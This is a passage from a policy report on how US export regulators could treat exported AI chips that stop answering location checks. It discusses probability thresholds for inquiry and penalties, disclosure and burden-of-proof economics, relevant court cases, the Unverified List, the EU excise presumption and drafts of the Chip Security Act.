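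They also defend adding up several weak charges, which criminal courts are reluctant to do. If an owner has unexplained silences at three sites, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of being a diversion, there is a 49 per cent chance that at least one is. BIS would have to allow for fleet size, though, since an honest owner of 50,000 chips will have far more unexplained silences than an honest owner of 50.

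### Why an inquiry needs less suspicion than a penalty

The harm from a wrong accusation depends on what follows from it. A wrongly fined company loses money and perhaps customers, but answering a mistaken BIS request for a photograph and a serial number takes an afternoon. An inquiry can also keep BIS from punishing an innocent company or missing a diversion, because BIS can still decide what to do after seeing the result.

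Doctors face the same choice when they can treat a patient, order a test or wait. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews a method that the physicians Pauker and Kassirer developed for making it. One study it covers gave clinicians hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis, and worked out thresholds from their decisions. If no test was available, the clinicians would treat a hospital patient in stable condition only if tuberculosis was at least 79.6 per cent likely. If a test was available, it was worth using from 8.2 per cent upwards, and treating without it made sense only above 97 per cent.

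We can calculate similar thresholds for chips. Suppose an inspection identifies 80 per cent of diverted chips but wrongly flags 5 per cent of lawful ones. As before, a wrong accusation counts as a loss of 1 and a missed diversion as a loss of 3. The inspection itself adds a loss of 0.05 on the same scale.

| Probability of diversion | Cheapest response |
|---|---|
| Below 4% | Do nothing |
| 4% to 58% | Inspect, and act on the result |
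| Above 58% | Treat the chip as diverted without inspecting |

If BIS can inspect, it should start to act when the chance of diversion reaches 4 per cent instead of 25 per cent, but it should wait until the chance reaches 58 per cent to impose a penalty without inspection. BIS should therefore inspect a silent chip with a 45 per cent chance of diversion.

These numbers are only illustrative, and the cost of an inspection is probably the least stable of them. With so few inspectors, sending one to Penang means forgoing a visit to Dubai. If a hundred sites need a visit in the same month, the lower threshold should rise. A written request costs less than a visit, so it could be worth sending at a lower probability, as long as the answers are reasonably informative.

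### When failing to offer proof implies guilt

The table treats the owner as passive, but the owner often knows where the chip is and can choose whether to prove it. Economists have studied this kind of choice since at least 1981, mostly for sellers who know more than buyers about what they are selling.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman 1981) gives the example of a seller with a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may be vague about it but may not lie. A seller with three apples could get a better price by saying "at least three" than by saying nothing, so a buyer who hears nothing should conclude that the box is empty. Likewise, a seller who says "at least six" must have exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Buyers assume the worst that is consistent with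 what they hear, so the seller does best by revealing everything.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can hide data about a product but cannot falsify it, and called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". A regulator could likewise reason that an owner who can show that a chip is in its rack gains by doing so, and that an owner who does not must therefore have something to hide.

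The argument depends on strong assumptions. Grossman assumed that disclosing and checking the information cost almost nothing, which may not be true for a chip. If proving an old chip's location costs $2,000 and the penalty for not proving it is a warning letter, many honest owners will accept the letter. Milgrom assumed that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding information, and pointed out that in a more realistic model the buyer would be unsure how much data the salesman has.

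Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied managers who keep news about their own firms from investors. Some managers have no news and cannot prove it, so a manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one of them. *With a Grain of Salt* (2023) restates the result as a cut-off. Managers disclose news better than a certain level and withhold the rest. When managers are more likely to have news, the cut-off is lower and they disclose more. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes several later models in which full disclosure also fails when people may lack evidence and cannot prove that they lack it.

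Honest chip owners can also be unable to prove what happened to a chip. Someone who scrapped a dead board two years ago and kept no certificate has no more proof than someone who sold the board to a smuggler. The more honest owners there are without records, the weaker a failure of proof is as evidence of diversion.

Suppose BIS asks the owners of all 10,000 chips in the illustrative fleet to prove where each chip is. Smugglers have diverted 200 of the chips, and suppose that nobody can supply proof for any of those. Bayes' rule then gives these results:

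| Lawful owners who can prove location | Lawful chips without proof | Probability of diversion if proof is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,900 | 4% |
| 90% | 980 | 17% |
| 98% | 196 | 51% |
| 99.5% | 49 | 80% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

The bottom row is the case Grossman and Milgrom described, and the others are closer to Dye's. If better record-keeping raises the share of honest owners with proof from 90 to 99.5 per cent, the number without proof falls from 980 to 49. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) makes the general point that, all else equal, silence more strongly suggests concealment when the silent party is more likely to have evidence.

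If the prior probability of diversion is 2 per cent and BIS requires a probability of at least 25 per cent to presume diversion, it could treat missing proof as diversion only if about 94 per cent or more of lawful owners could supply that proof. A 50 per cent threshold raises that figure to 98 per cent. For a trusted cloud company with a prior of 0.1 per cent, missing proof would imply only a 17 per cent chance of diversion, even if 99.5 per cent of such companies had proof.

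A presumption of diversion is therefore better justified when the owner can easily disprove it. This is easiest for a working chip on an open network, since the owner only has to let it report. It is harder for a burned-out chip, but the owner can still hand over the board. An owner who scrapped a chip before any rule required records may have no proof at all, and a presumption in such cases would mostly catch honest people.

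Some owners will have evidence against themselves. A company might discover, for example, that one of its managers sold 20 chips to an unknown buyer. Until it reports the sale, it looks like a company that has lost its paperwork. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) describes a model in which a party that cares enough about the near future can withhold bad evidence for an arbitrarily long time, in equilibria where it discloses good evidence immediately. BIS could discourage delay by treating companies that report such a loss promptly more leniently than those that wait.

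### Which side can prove its case more cheaply

The disclosure models explain what a failure to provide proof would mean, but not who should have to provide it. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997) examines which party should have to produce evidence in order to keep the total cost of evidence as low as possible. It does not address how convincing the evidence must be.

In their model, both sides know what the evidence shows. Whoever has the burden presents the evidence only if it helps, and the other side never bothers. If BIS has the burden, it spends money only when the chip is diverted, and if the owner has it, the owner spends money only when the chip is lawful. BIS should therefore have the burden if:

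probability of diversion × BIS's cost of proving diversion < probability that the chip is lawful × owner's cost of proving that

At a prior of 2 per cent, a chip is 49 times as likely to be lawful as diverted, so BIS's cost of proof would have to be more than 49 times the owner's to justify putting the burden on the owner. Once a missed check-in raises the probability of diversion to 45 per cent, that threshold falls to about 1.2 times. Requiring every owner to regularly prove the location of every chip by hand would therefore waste much effort, while requiring this proof only for silent chips could be sensible.

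BIS's costs are probably much higher than the owner's, since the owner may only need to walk to a rack. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other, which narrows the gap between their costs. Hay and Spier note that some gap remains, because a party that doesn't know which files matter may have to search them all. BIS is in a worse position than an ordinary plaintiff because it cannot simply demand a foreign reseller's files.

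Courts already follow this logic in many ordinary disputes. If goods are damaged in a warehouse-keeper's care, courts often presume that the keeper was negligent, because the keeper is better placed to find out what happened. Taxpayers generally have to support their own figures in the US Tax Court. A debtor who claims to have paid has to prove it, because producing a receipt is easier than proving that no payment arrived.

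Hay and Spier also explain why the burden of producing evidence is separate from the standard of proof. Suppose a court knows that a defendant holds conclusive evidence of what happened, and everyone expects the defendant to lose without it. If the defendant presents nothing, the court can infer that the evidence was damaging, whether the law requires 1 per cent certainty or 99. The inference is sound partly because of that shared expectation. Once chip owners know that missing proof will count against them, honest owners will produce whatever they have, which makes those who produce nothing more suspect. If owners expected BIS to prove diversion, few would come forward, and BIS could infer little from an owner's failure to do so.

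But this reasoning works only if the owner has the evidence. The model assumes that both sides can get it at a low enough cost to make presenting it worthwhile. An owner who scrapped a board and kept no record has practically no way to prove it, so putting the burden on that owner decides the case against them without saving any money on evidence.

Under Hay and Spier's assumptions, who has the burden doesn't affect whether people obey the law, as long as the law itself is efficient, but they did not claim that this holds in practice. Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, started from behaviour and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. When a dispute is about how one party behaved, the incentives are strongest if the other party has the burden, which for a silent chip would be BIS. Both results can be right, because Sanchirico was measuring the strength of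 incentives, whereas Hay and Spier were minimising the cost of evidence. For chips, cost seems the more pressing concern, because BIS could not afford to investigate every silence itself.

### Penalties, licences and lawful conduct

In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) asked how strong evidence should have to be, leaving aside who should produce it. Kaplow's main objection to the usual standards is that they have a tribunal look back at one case and ask how likely the accused is to be guilty. A fine has most of its effect before any case begins, when people who might break the law think about the risk of being fined. Law-abiding people think about that risk too, and some give up a useful activity because a tribunal might wrongly fine them, an effect Kaplow calls chilling.

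The best standard of proof for a fine therefore depends on how many harmful acts it would prevent, how many lawful ones it would discourage, and how much each matters. Weak evidence should be enough if the harm is extreme and easy to deter, and there is little lawful conduct to discourage. If the fine would barely deter offenders but would discourage many honest people from lawful conduct, the evidence should be strong.

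Chips have features of both cases. One smuggled chip does little harm, but hundreds of thousands may matter a great deal. An established server maker with a reputation to protect would probably respond to the threat of a fine, but a shell company that plans to vanish would not. A strict fine could therefore fall mainly on honest owners, who would still be around to pay it.

Licensing is different because the decision controls what happens next. Kaplow compares it to medical treatment, and says the agency should weigh the harm that refusal would prevent if the applicant is a bad risk against the benefit it would block if the applicant is a good one. This is essentially the formula for the action threshold. The figure of 25 per cent, or whatever figure the true harms and benefits imply, is therefore a better guide to refusing an owner's next shipment than to fining the owner for the last one.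 Revoking an existing licence is a mixture of the two, since it punishes past conduct and prevents future harm.

### How people would respond to a strict rule

Suppose BIS announced that it would fine an owner $30,000, roughly the price of one chip, for every silent chip the owner could not account for within 30 days. Many owners would prepare by adding a second network connection, keeping dead boards and getting a certificate for everything they scrapped. If this raised the share of lawful owners with proof from 90 to 99.5 per cent, the presumption of diversion would become much more accurate. It would be least accurate in the first year, before owners had built up their records, which is an argument for phasing in the rule.

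Other lawful buyers would leave. If 10 per cent of lawful chips stopped reporting each year without an adequate explanation, the fine would add an average of $3,000 a year to the cost of owning each chip. At 0.5 per cent, it would add $150. Buyers who gained less than this added cost from owning a chip would rent computing power or look for another supplier instead. Those who left would tend to be small firms with poor records or unreliable power. Large cloud companies would be more likely to stay because they can spread the cost of a compliance office over many thousands of chips.

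The departure of honest buyers with poor records could make the rule look better than it is. Kaplow shows that requiring stronger evidence can increase the number of wrongful penalties, because more law-abiding people take up the activity and some of them end up before a tribunal. Presuming diversion could have the opposite effect. As honest buyers with poor records left, BIS would fine fewer innocent owners, and a larger share of its fines would be correct. Neither figure would include the loss to the buyers who left.

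The fine would give smugglers more to gain from false reports. A false report that BIS accepted would be worth up to $30,000 per chip, and more if it also protected the owner's future licences. Suppose half of the diverted chips came with false proof that BIS accepted, and 99.5 per cent of lawful owners had real proof. BIS would then have cleared 100 diverted chips, and the chance that a chip without proof had been diverted would be 67 per cent instead of 80.

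A stricter rule on chips that stop reporting therefore requires stricter checks on the proof owners offer. *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (2007) examined civil courts where the parties may distort the evidence, and found that the ordinary civil standard of proof can still give people the right incentives if courts exclude certain kinds of evidence. BIS could similarly refuse to count proof that is easy to fake, such as a photograph of a serial-number sticker. But each exclusion would leave some honest owners with no proof to offer, so a failure to provide proof would be weaker evidence of diversion.

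## Existing law: presumptions and burdens of proof in export control and customs

No US rule yet covers what BIS may conclude when an exported chip stops responding to location checks. To fine the owner, the agency would have to use its general rules on export violations, which put nearly all of the burden of proof on the government. Other export control and customs rules already let officials act when information is missing, sometimes without finding wrongdoing.

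### What the government must prove today

Diverting a chip violates the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS enforces. According to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, investigations often run in parallel, with BIS bringing the civil case and the Justice Department prosecuting wilful or knowing misconduct.

In most civil cases, BIS does not have to show that anyone meant to break the law. In Iran Air v. Kugelman (1993), a federal appeals court held that the Commerce Department could fine an exporter without proving that the exporter knew of the violation. But BIS must still prove that the violation happened. For the eight chips in Penang that stopped reporting, it would have to show that somebody diverted them.

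The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 entitles the company to a formal hearing before any fine, and BIS must prove its case to an administrative law judge by a preponderance of the evidence. The maximum fine is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. The fixed sum was originally $300,000 and has since been raised for inflation. BIS can also revoke the company's licences or bar it from exporting.

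BIS can use circumstantial evidence, so a long silence could help prove a case alongside shipping records or suspicious payments. Silence alone would rarely be enough. In the illustrative fleet, the 45 per cent chance of diversion falls short of a preponderance of the evidence. The chance after 90 days, 77 per cent, exceeds that standard, but a judge would want to know where the figure came from, and nobody has measured the rates used to calculate it.

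A company that ignores the case can lose without any such evidence. It has 30 days to answer BIS's charging letter. If it does not answer and BIS requests a default, the judge must find the facts as BIS alleged them. BIS could therefore win a fine against a shell company that has vanished, though it might never collect it.

To secure a criminal conviction, prosecutors must prove every element beyond reasonable doubt, including that the defendant acted wilfully, which generally means knowing the conduct was illegal. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. Prosecutors used a failed check alongside other evidence in the 2025 complaint against the people behind ALX Solutions, a Californian company. ALX had failed a BIS inspection in Singapore, Morrison Foerster reports, and the complaint also cited false product classifications, buyers with no equipment to run the chips, and payments from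 companies that had received none of the goods.

BIS could avoid having to prove diversion by requiring the owner, as a licence condition, to account within 30 days for any chip that stops reporting. Breaking a licence condition is itself a violation, so BIS would have to prove only that the chip stopped reporting and that the owner gave no account. The owner would be liable for failing to account for the chip, which is a lesser accusation than smuggling.

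When the government seizes goods that someone is trying to export illegally, customs procedure requires it to show probable cause. Anyone who wants the goods back must then prove that they are not subject to forfeiture. Congress put the burden of proof on the government in most other civil forfeitures in 2000, but it exempted customs and illegal-export seizures. The customs procedure applies only when officials have the goods, so it does not cover a chip that has gone missing from a rack in Penang.

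### What counts as knowledge

Some export rules apply only to people with "knowledge". For example, it is illegal to sell, finance or service an item knowing that somebody has exported it unlawfully. Similarly, Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they knew that the reseller intended to divert the chips.

BIS defines knowledge to include "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will occur. It infers this awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning them. The wording resembles that of the Model Penal Code, which many US states have drawn on, but leaves out the Code's exception for someone who actually believes the fact is false.

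BIS has never set a numerical threshold for "high probability". In *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004), it proposed to replace the phrase with "more likely than not" and to judge people by what a reasonable person would have known. The current definition still has the old wording. The change would probably have lowered the threshold, since an event with a 51 per cent chance is more likely than not but hardly highly probable. A seller's belief that a silent chip had a 45 per cent chance of being in China would meet neither standard.

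A warning from outside can be enough for BIS to allege knowledge. In a case against Unisol, the agency relied on a notification another company had sent Unisol about a camera sale. GW Thompson Law, a law firm's blog, questioned this because the charging letter did not address whether anyone at Unisol had read the message. An automated email about a chip that has stopped reporting could raise the same problem if it went to an inbox that nobody checked.

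BIS can also warn a whole industry at once. In May 2025 it published guidance that certain Chinese-designed chips, including some of Huawei's Ascend line, had probably been made in violation of US rules. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes this as conferring BIS's knowledge on industry, and Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* calls it the agency's first "high probability" presumption warning. After the guidance, a company that bought one of these chips could hardly claim ignorance. BIS could similarly publish the serial numbers of chips that had not reported for months, so that resellers and repair shops would have notice if they were offered one.

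### Whether a silent chip is a red flag for a seller

BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance describes a red flag as an abnormal circumstance suggesting that goods may be going to the wrong place, user or use. If there are no red flags, a seller can generally rely on what the customer has said and has no duty to verify it, but a red flag requires the seller to inquire. The sale can go ahead if the customer's explanation holds up. If the seller proceeds when it does not, BIS may treat the seller as having known about any violation that follows. A seller who still has doubts should drop the sale or take the matter to BIS.

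Neither list of red flags includes a chip that has stopped reporting. The 11 red flags that BIS added for AI chips in its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) mostly describe things a seller can notice before shipping, such as an unknown installation address or a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough power and cooling. Both lists are only illustrative, so a chip's failure to report could still count as a red flag.

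A chip's silence would matter mainly for the seller's next transaction. If a chip goes silent in March, that does not show that the seller had knowledge when it shipped the chip a year earlier. But if the same customer orders 500 more in April, the seller has to decide whether the silence is abnormal. With 2 per cent of lawful chips silent at any moment, a customer with 1,000 chips would normally have about 20 silent ones, so eight would be unremarkable. Four hundred would be a clear red flag if they stayed silent after the rest of the building had resumed reporting. An evasive answer from the customer about the silence would add to the suspicion, since evasiveness is already on BIS's general list of red flags.

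A request for repairs or a software update could also trigger the duty to inquire. One listed red flag, uncertainty about whether an item had the licence it needed, expressly covers requests to service, install or upgrade the item. If a repair shop in Hong Kong receives a chip that stopped reporting in Malaysia, the shop should ask how it got there.

The guidance also forbids "self-blinding", which means cutting off information that would normally reach the company. A chip designer that ran the location check but told its staff to delete the alerts would be self-blinding. The prohibition probably doesn't apply to a designer that never built a check, because it covers information that already comes in. Existing law therefore gives companies a reason not to collect location data, since each alert that a chip has stopped reporting could create a duty to ask questions.

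One red flag goes further by specifying what a seller must do if it can't find the answer. A seller that knows a foreign customer has an owner on the Entity List must determine the size of the owner's stake. If it can't, it must get any licence that the owner's listing would require. This requirement is part of BIS's Affiliates Rule, which extends restrictions on listed companies to firms they own. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the rule's suspension until 10 January 2027.

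### Presumptions of denial and presumptions of fact

Export lawyers often use "presumption" in a different sense. A presumption of denial is a licensing policy under which BIS will probably refuse an application. BIS applied this policy to certain AI chips going to China until January 2026, when it began reviewing applications case by case if they met set conditions. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant has to persuade the agency that the export is acceptable, even if the facts are undisputed. A refusal does not imply that the applicant has ever broken a rule.

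BIS could adopt this kind of presumption for companies with too many chips that have stopped reporting without explanation, and it would not have to find that anyone had diverted them. A presumption of diversion, by contrast, would treat the chips as already diverted.

ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains BIS's existing presumption about the type of chip that a factory or packaging firm is exporting. That presumption is also one of fact, but the factory has the chip and can measure it. For a related rule based on transistor counts, BIS even offers a shortcut, multiplying transistor density by the chip's area. An owner whose chip went to a scrapyard two years ago has nothing comparable to measure.

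### The Unverified List

The closest US precedent for acting when a chip stops reporting is the Unverified List, which names foreign companies and people that BIS has tried and failed to check. BIS (2002) created the list to warn exporters about parties to past transactions whom officials had been unable to visit.

The visits are called end-use checks. BIS makes some before granting a licence and others after shipment, to see whether the goods are where they should be. The current rule, published in eCFR's *Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country)*, allows BIS to list a party if it cannot complete a check satisfactorily for reasons outside the US government's control and so cannot confirm that the party is legitimate and reliable. The rule gives three examples:

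- The party cannot show what happened to the goods.
- BIS cannot find or contact the party, or cannot confirm that it is genuine.
- The host government's lack of cooperation prevents the check.

An owner who could not account for a silent chip during an end-use check would fit the first example. A missed check-in would not be enough by itself, because BIS would first have to attempt an end-use check. The rule also does not require BIS to list everyone who fails a check, so BIS could leave a company that had lost one board out of 5,000 off the list.

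Listed companies can still buy American goods, but under stricter rules. Sellers cannot use licence exceptions, which allow some exports without an individual licence. For goods that need no licence, the buyer must first sign a statement giving its addresses, the end use, the end user and the final country. The buyer must also promise not to pass the goods to anyone prohibited, to hand over records, and to cooperate with end-use checks on anything it has handled in the past five years. Most buyers of AI chips in Malaysia or Thailand have needed a licence since November 2026, so the statement would seldom apply to them. The listing could still hurt their licence applications, because BIS would be deciding whether to trust a company it had publicly said it could not verify.

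BIS removes a company from the list after a successful check. The company can also apply in writing for removal, with evidence that it is legitimate, and a senior enforcement official makes the final decision. If the company's own government is blocking the check, BIS may accept another form of verification. FinIntegrity, which covers financial-crime compliance, reports that BIS removed one Chinese company and one Saudi company in October 2024 after verifying them. It also notes that the list is not meant as a punishment.

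On 7 October 2022, BIS made the penalty for staying on the Unverified List much heavier. It announced that it would begin adding a company to the list if a foreign government prevented a check for 60 days after BIS requested it. If another 60 days passed without a check, BIS would begin moving the company to the Entity List. Most exports to companies on that list need a licence, which BIS often refuses. In December 2022, BIS moved nine Russian parties to the Entity List because Russia was still preventing checks. It also took 25 Chinese companies off the Unverified List after China allowed checks.

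The policy seems to have had a lasting effect in China. Export Compliance Daily quoted a BIS official crediting it with continued improvement in Chinese cooperation, although the agency had also added 13 more Chinese companies that it could not verify. The threat worked by penalizing companies for their government's refusal, which is hard on those that would have let the inspectors in.

Recent changes have mostly not affected the list. As of August 2026, the rule had not been amended since December 2013, and the suspended Affiliates Rule does not extend to companies owned by unverified parties. BIS has instead made more use of the Entity List. Its 2025 guidance warned foreign companies that BIS could add them to it for acting against US security interests, for example by training certain AI models for Chinese firms, even if they had broken no rule. In November 2026, BIS added that it would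 consider Entity List designations and temporary export bans for foreign parties involved in evasion in countries that tolerate it.

BIS could therefore respond to silent chips today without presuming that anyone diverted them. It could inspect the site, list an owner who failed to produce the chips, and delist the owner if the chips turned up. This would work less well against a front company set up to make one purchase, which would lose little from being listed. Each listing would also require at least a serious attempt at an inspection, so the shortage of inspectors would limit how many silent chips BIS could pursue.

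### Goods that never arrive: the EU excise rule

European tax law contains a presumption about missing goods. EU countries let approved traders move alcohol, tobacco and energy products between warehouses before anyone has paid excise duty on them. The trader normally provides a financial guarantee, and the receiving warehouse must report receipt through a shared computer system within five working days.

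Suppose a lorry of vodka leaves Poland for Spain and no report of its arrival comes. If the vodka has not arrived and nobody has found out what went wrong, Directive 2020/262 deems an irregularity to have occurred in Poland when the journey began, and the duty falls due there. The trader can prevent this by proving, within four months of the start of the journey, that the vodka arrived or that the irregularity happened elsewhere. If the guarantor could not have known that the vodka was missing, the authorities must allow another month for this proof after telling the guarantor.

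The Court of Justice of the EU held in BP Europa (2016), a case under the previous directive, that the same presumption applies when only part of a consignment is missing. The rules also protect honest traders. Nobody owes duty on goods completely destroyed by accident if the trader can prove the loss. If investigators establish within three years that the irregularity happened in another country, the duty is payable there and the first country refunds what it collected.

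An "irregularity" means only that the journey did not end properly, so the trader is not presumed to be a smuggler. The main consequence is that somebody pays the tax that would have been due if the vodka had gone on sale. A fine for diverting a chip, by contrast, would imply wrongdoing and could exceed the chip's price.

The excise rule also depends on an expected arrival. It would suit a newly exported chip with a deadline for its first check-in, since the exporter knows what it shipped, where the chip was going and roughly when it should be running. An installed chip that stops reporting after two years has no expected arrival, and its owner may have had no reason to keep proof of where it was on a particular day.

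### What the Constitution requires in a criminal case

The Constitution's guarantee of due process limits when US law may treat one fact as proof of another. In Tot v. United States (1943), the Supreme Court considered a law that banned people convicted of violent crimes from receiving guns shipped across state lines. If such a person had a gun, the law presumed he had received it in this way after the ban took effect. Frank Tot said he had bought his pistol years earlier. The Court struck down the presumption because it found no rational connection between having a gun and when or how the owner got it.

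The government argued that Tot was better placed to explain where the gun came from. The Court replied that this is true of most criminal defendants, so it cannot by itself justify a presumption. A chip's owner also usually knows more about the chip than BIS does, but that is relevant only if a failure to report is already good evidence of diversion.

Leary v. United States (1969) set a more exact test. Customs officers at the Texas border had found marijuana on Timothy Leary's daughter and in the car they were travelling in. A federal law let jurors infer from possession that the drug was illegally imported and that the defendant knew it. The Court held that a criminal presumption is invalid unless there is "substantial assurance" that the presumed fact is more likely than not to follow from the proved one. It examined surveys and official reports on the marijuana trade and found no adequate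 basis for concluding that most people with marijuana knew it came from abroad.

A year later the Court applied the test to heroin and cocaine. It upheld a similar inference for heroin because practically all heroin in the United States was imported. It rejected the inference for cocaine because American companies lawfully produced much more cocaine than smugglers brought in, and some of that lawful supply was stolen.

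A presumption that silent chips were diverted looks more like the cocaine case. In the illustrative fleet, 196 of the 356 silent chips were lawful, so the presumption would fail even the more-likely-than-not test. After 90 days of unexplained silence, the probability of diversion would be 77 per cent, which might pass. But a court following Leary would want evidence of how often lawful and diverted chips go silent, and for now those rates are only assumed.

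The test also depends on whether jurors must accept the presumption. In County Court of Ulster County v. Allen (1979), the Court accepted a presumption that everyone in a car possessed the guns found in it, because jurors were free to reject it and the other evidence supported it. If jurors must accept a presumption unless the defendant rebuts it, a court judges whether it holds across all cases. The prosecution cannot then rely on the presumption alone unless the proved fact is enough to show guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The law also may not make defendants disprove an element of the crime, as the Court confirmed in Francis v. Franklin (1985).

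A prosecutor could therefore probably ask jurors to consider a chip's failure to report along with other evidence. For a buyer already 50 per cent likely to be a front, 90 days without a report would raise the probability of diversion above 99 per cent. But the prosecutor would also have to prove the facts that support the starting figure of 50 per cent, such as false leases or payments from China.

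Even proof that a chip was diverted would not establish that its owner was guilty. In Leary v. United States, the Supreme Court rejected the inference that a person who possessed marijuana knew it had been illegally imported, and a chip owner could make a similar argument. A warehouse worker may have stolen the chip, or a customer may have lied about where it was going. The chip's failure to report would not show that the owner acted wilfully.

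### What it requires in a civil case

Courts apply a much easier test to civil presumptions. In Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining Co. (1976), coal companies challenged a law on compensation for black lung disease. If a miner had the disease and had worked in mines for at least ten years, the law presumed that the work had caused it, and the company could try to prove otherwise. The Court upheld the presumption, requiring only some rational connection between the fact proved and the fact presumed, and an inference that was not purely arbitrary. It declined to apply Leary's stricter test, which it treated as a test for criminal cases.

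Silence would probably meet this standard if it lasted long enough for most faults to end. In the illustrative fleet, such silence is 40 times as common among diverted chips as among lawful ones, and Turner Elkhorn does not require the presumed fact to be more likely than not. The connection between silence and diversion would be much weaker for a chip that had left the factory a month earlier and was probably still in its box. The owner would also need a fair chance to rebut the presumption.

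Two older railway cases suggest how much the chance to rebut a presumption matters. In 1910 the Supreme Court upheld a Mississippi law that presumed negligence when a moving train hurt somebody, because the railway had only to produce some evidence of what had happened. In 1929 it struck down a Georgia law under which the presumption still counted as evidence after the railway had produced evidence against it. Courts have since become more tolerant of civil presumptions, but one that requires the owner only to produce evidence remains safer, partly because Turner Elkhorn concerned compensation for sick miners, and judges might scrutinize a presumption that led to a fine more closely.

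The heavier kind of presumption, under which the owner must prove that the chip was not diverted, would probably need an act of Congress. The formal hearing that precedes a fine follows the Administrative Procedure Act, which puts the burden of proof on the party seeking the order unless a statute provides otherwise. In Director, OWCP v. Greenwich Collieries (1994), another black lung case, the Supreme Court held that "burden of proof" in the Act means the burden of persuasion, and it struck down a Labor Department rule that let miners win when the evidence was evenly balanced. A chip owner could make the same argument against a BIS regulation that let the agency win when the evidence was evenly balanced.

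### How far foreign owners could rely on these limits

Most chips that stop reporting would belong to companies outside the United States, and many of those companies could not invoke the Constitution. In Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International (2020), the Supreme Court stated that foreign citizens outside US territory have no constitutional rights. The Court applied this rule to foreign affiliates of American organisations because the affiliates were legally separate. If an American cloud company owned its chips through a Malaysian subsidiary, the subsidiary might therefore be unable to raise a due process claim.

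In an American criminal trial, prosecutors would have to satisfy Leary and the reasonable-doubt standard whatever the defendant's nationality. Foreign companies with property or a real presence in the United States may also have due process rights. The federal appeals court in Washington recognised such rights for an Iranian opposition group in 2001, two years after denying them to groups with no US property or presence. A server in Johor would not count as US property, but an office in California probably would.

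Foreign companies have the protections that Congress has written into law, so a company in Penang facing a fine is entitled to the same hearing as one in Texas, with BIS carrying the burden of persuasion. BIS doesn't have to hold such a hearing before it refuses a licence or puts a company on the Unverified List or the Entity List. Courts seldom interfere with these decisions, because the Export Control Reform Act excludes most of the usual grounds for reviewing agency action. In 2022, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Entity List listing of Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that had challenged it. BIS therefore has the most freedom to act on a chip's failure to report when it is deciding whether to let the owner buy more chips.

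## Rules proposed for AI chips that do not report

No US rule yet requires anyone to tell BIS when an exported chip stops reporting. The Chip Security Act could change that, but its drafters have rewritten it several times since May 2025. Under the earlier versions, BIS would never have learned about most chips that stopped reporting. Nvidia has started its own scheme, and researchers have proposed others.

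### From "credible information" to a failure to confirm

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025. The copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips (*Chip Security Act 2025*, 2025). It would also have required export licence holders to report promptly if they obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or had been the target of tampering. Huizenga's discussion draft from August 2025, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), kept the same reporting trigger but gave Commerce a year to require location verification.

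A missed check-in hardly fits this wording. If a chip in Penang has not replied since March, the licence holder does not know where it is or who has it. Blocking the replies might count as tampering, since the draft's definition includes efforts to disable a security mechanism, but the licence holder would need some reason to think someone had blocked them on purpose. The draft also doesn't require licence holders to look for information, so an exporter who asked few questions would have little to report.

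By March 2026 the central requirement had changed. The committee version that Rehman quotes gives Commerce a year to require reliable verification of whether a chip has been illegally diverted to "destinations of concern", rather than location verification as such.

Under Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (28 June 2026), Commerce's final rule "may include" a duty to inform BIS whenever a chip's security mechanism fails to confirm that the chip has not been illegally diverted to a destination of concern. Those destinations are countries under a US arms embargo and any others that Commerce adds.

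Unlike the 2025 trigger, which required evidence that something was wrong, the June trigger requires only a lack of evidence that the chip is in an acceptable place. A chip that does not report would therefore meet it. But a report made under this trigger would not be a finding of diversion, and the amendment contains no presumption of diversion. BIS would still have to prove diversion before fining anyone for it.

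| | August 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for a report | Credible information of a wrong location, wrong user or tampering | Failure to confirm that the chip is not in a destination of concern |
| Is the report compulsory? | Yes | Only if Commerce puts it in the final rule |
| Who reports | The holder of the export licence or other authorisation | Commerce decides after public comment |
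| Time allowed | "Promptly" | A reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism, set by Commerce |
| Does silence alone count? | Probably not | Yes |

The June wording is narrower than the August wording in one respect, because it covers diversion to another country but not to the wrong user within the same country. If an exporter learned that a Malaysian reseller had sold chips to an unlicensed Chinese-owned firm in Malaysia, the August draft would have required the exporter to report the sale. The June clause would not, because the chips never left Malaysia. Other export rules would still forbid the sale.

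It covers slow replies as well as missing ones. If Commerce adopted the stricter of IAPS's two assumptions about signal speed, perhaps half of the world's lawful chips would have to be reported.

A chip still in its shipping crate would also meet the trigger. The amendment allows time to verify or repair a security mechanism but sets no deadline for installing a chip, so Commerce would have to add one to the rule.

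### How long an owner would have

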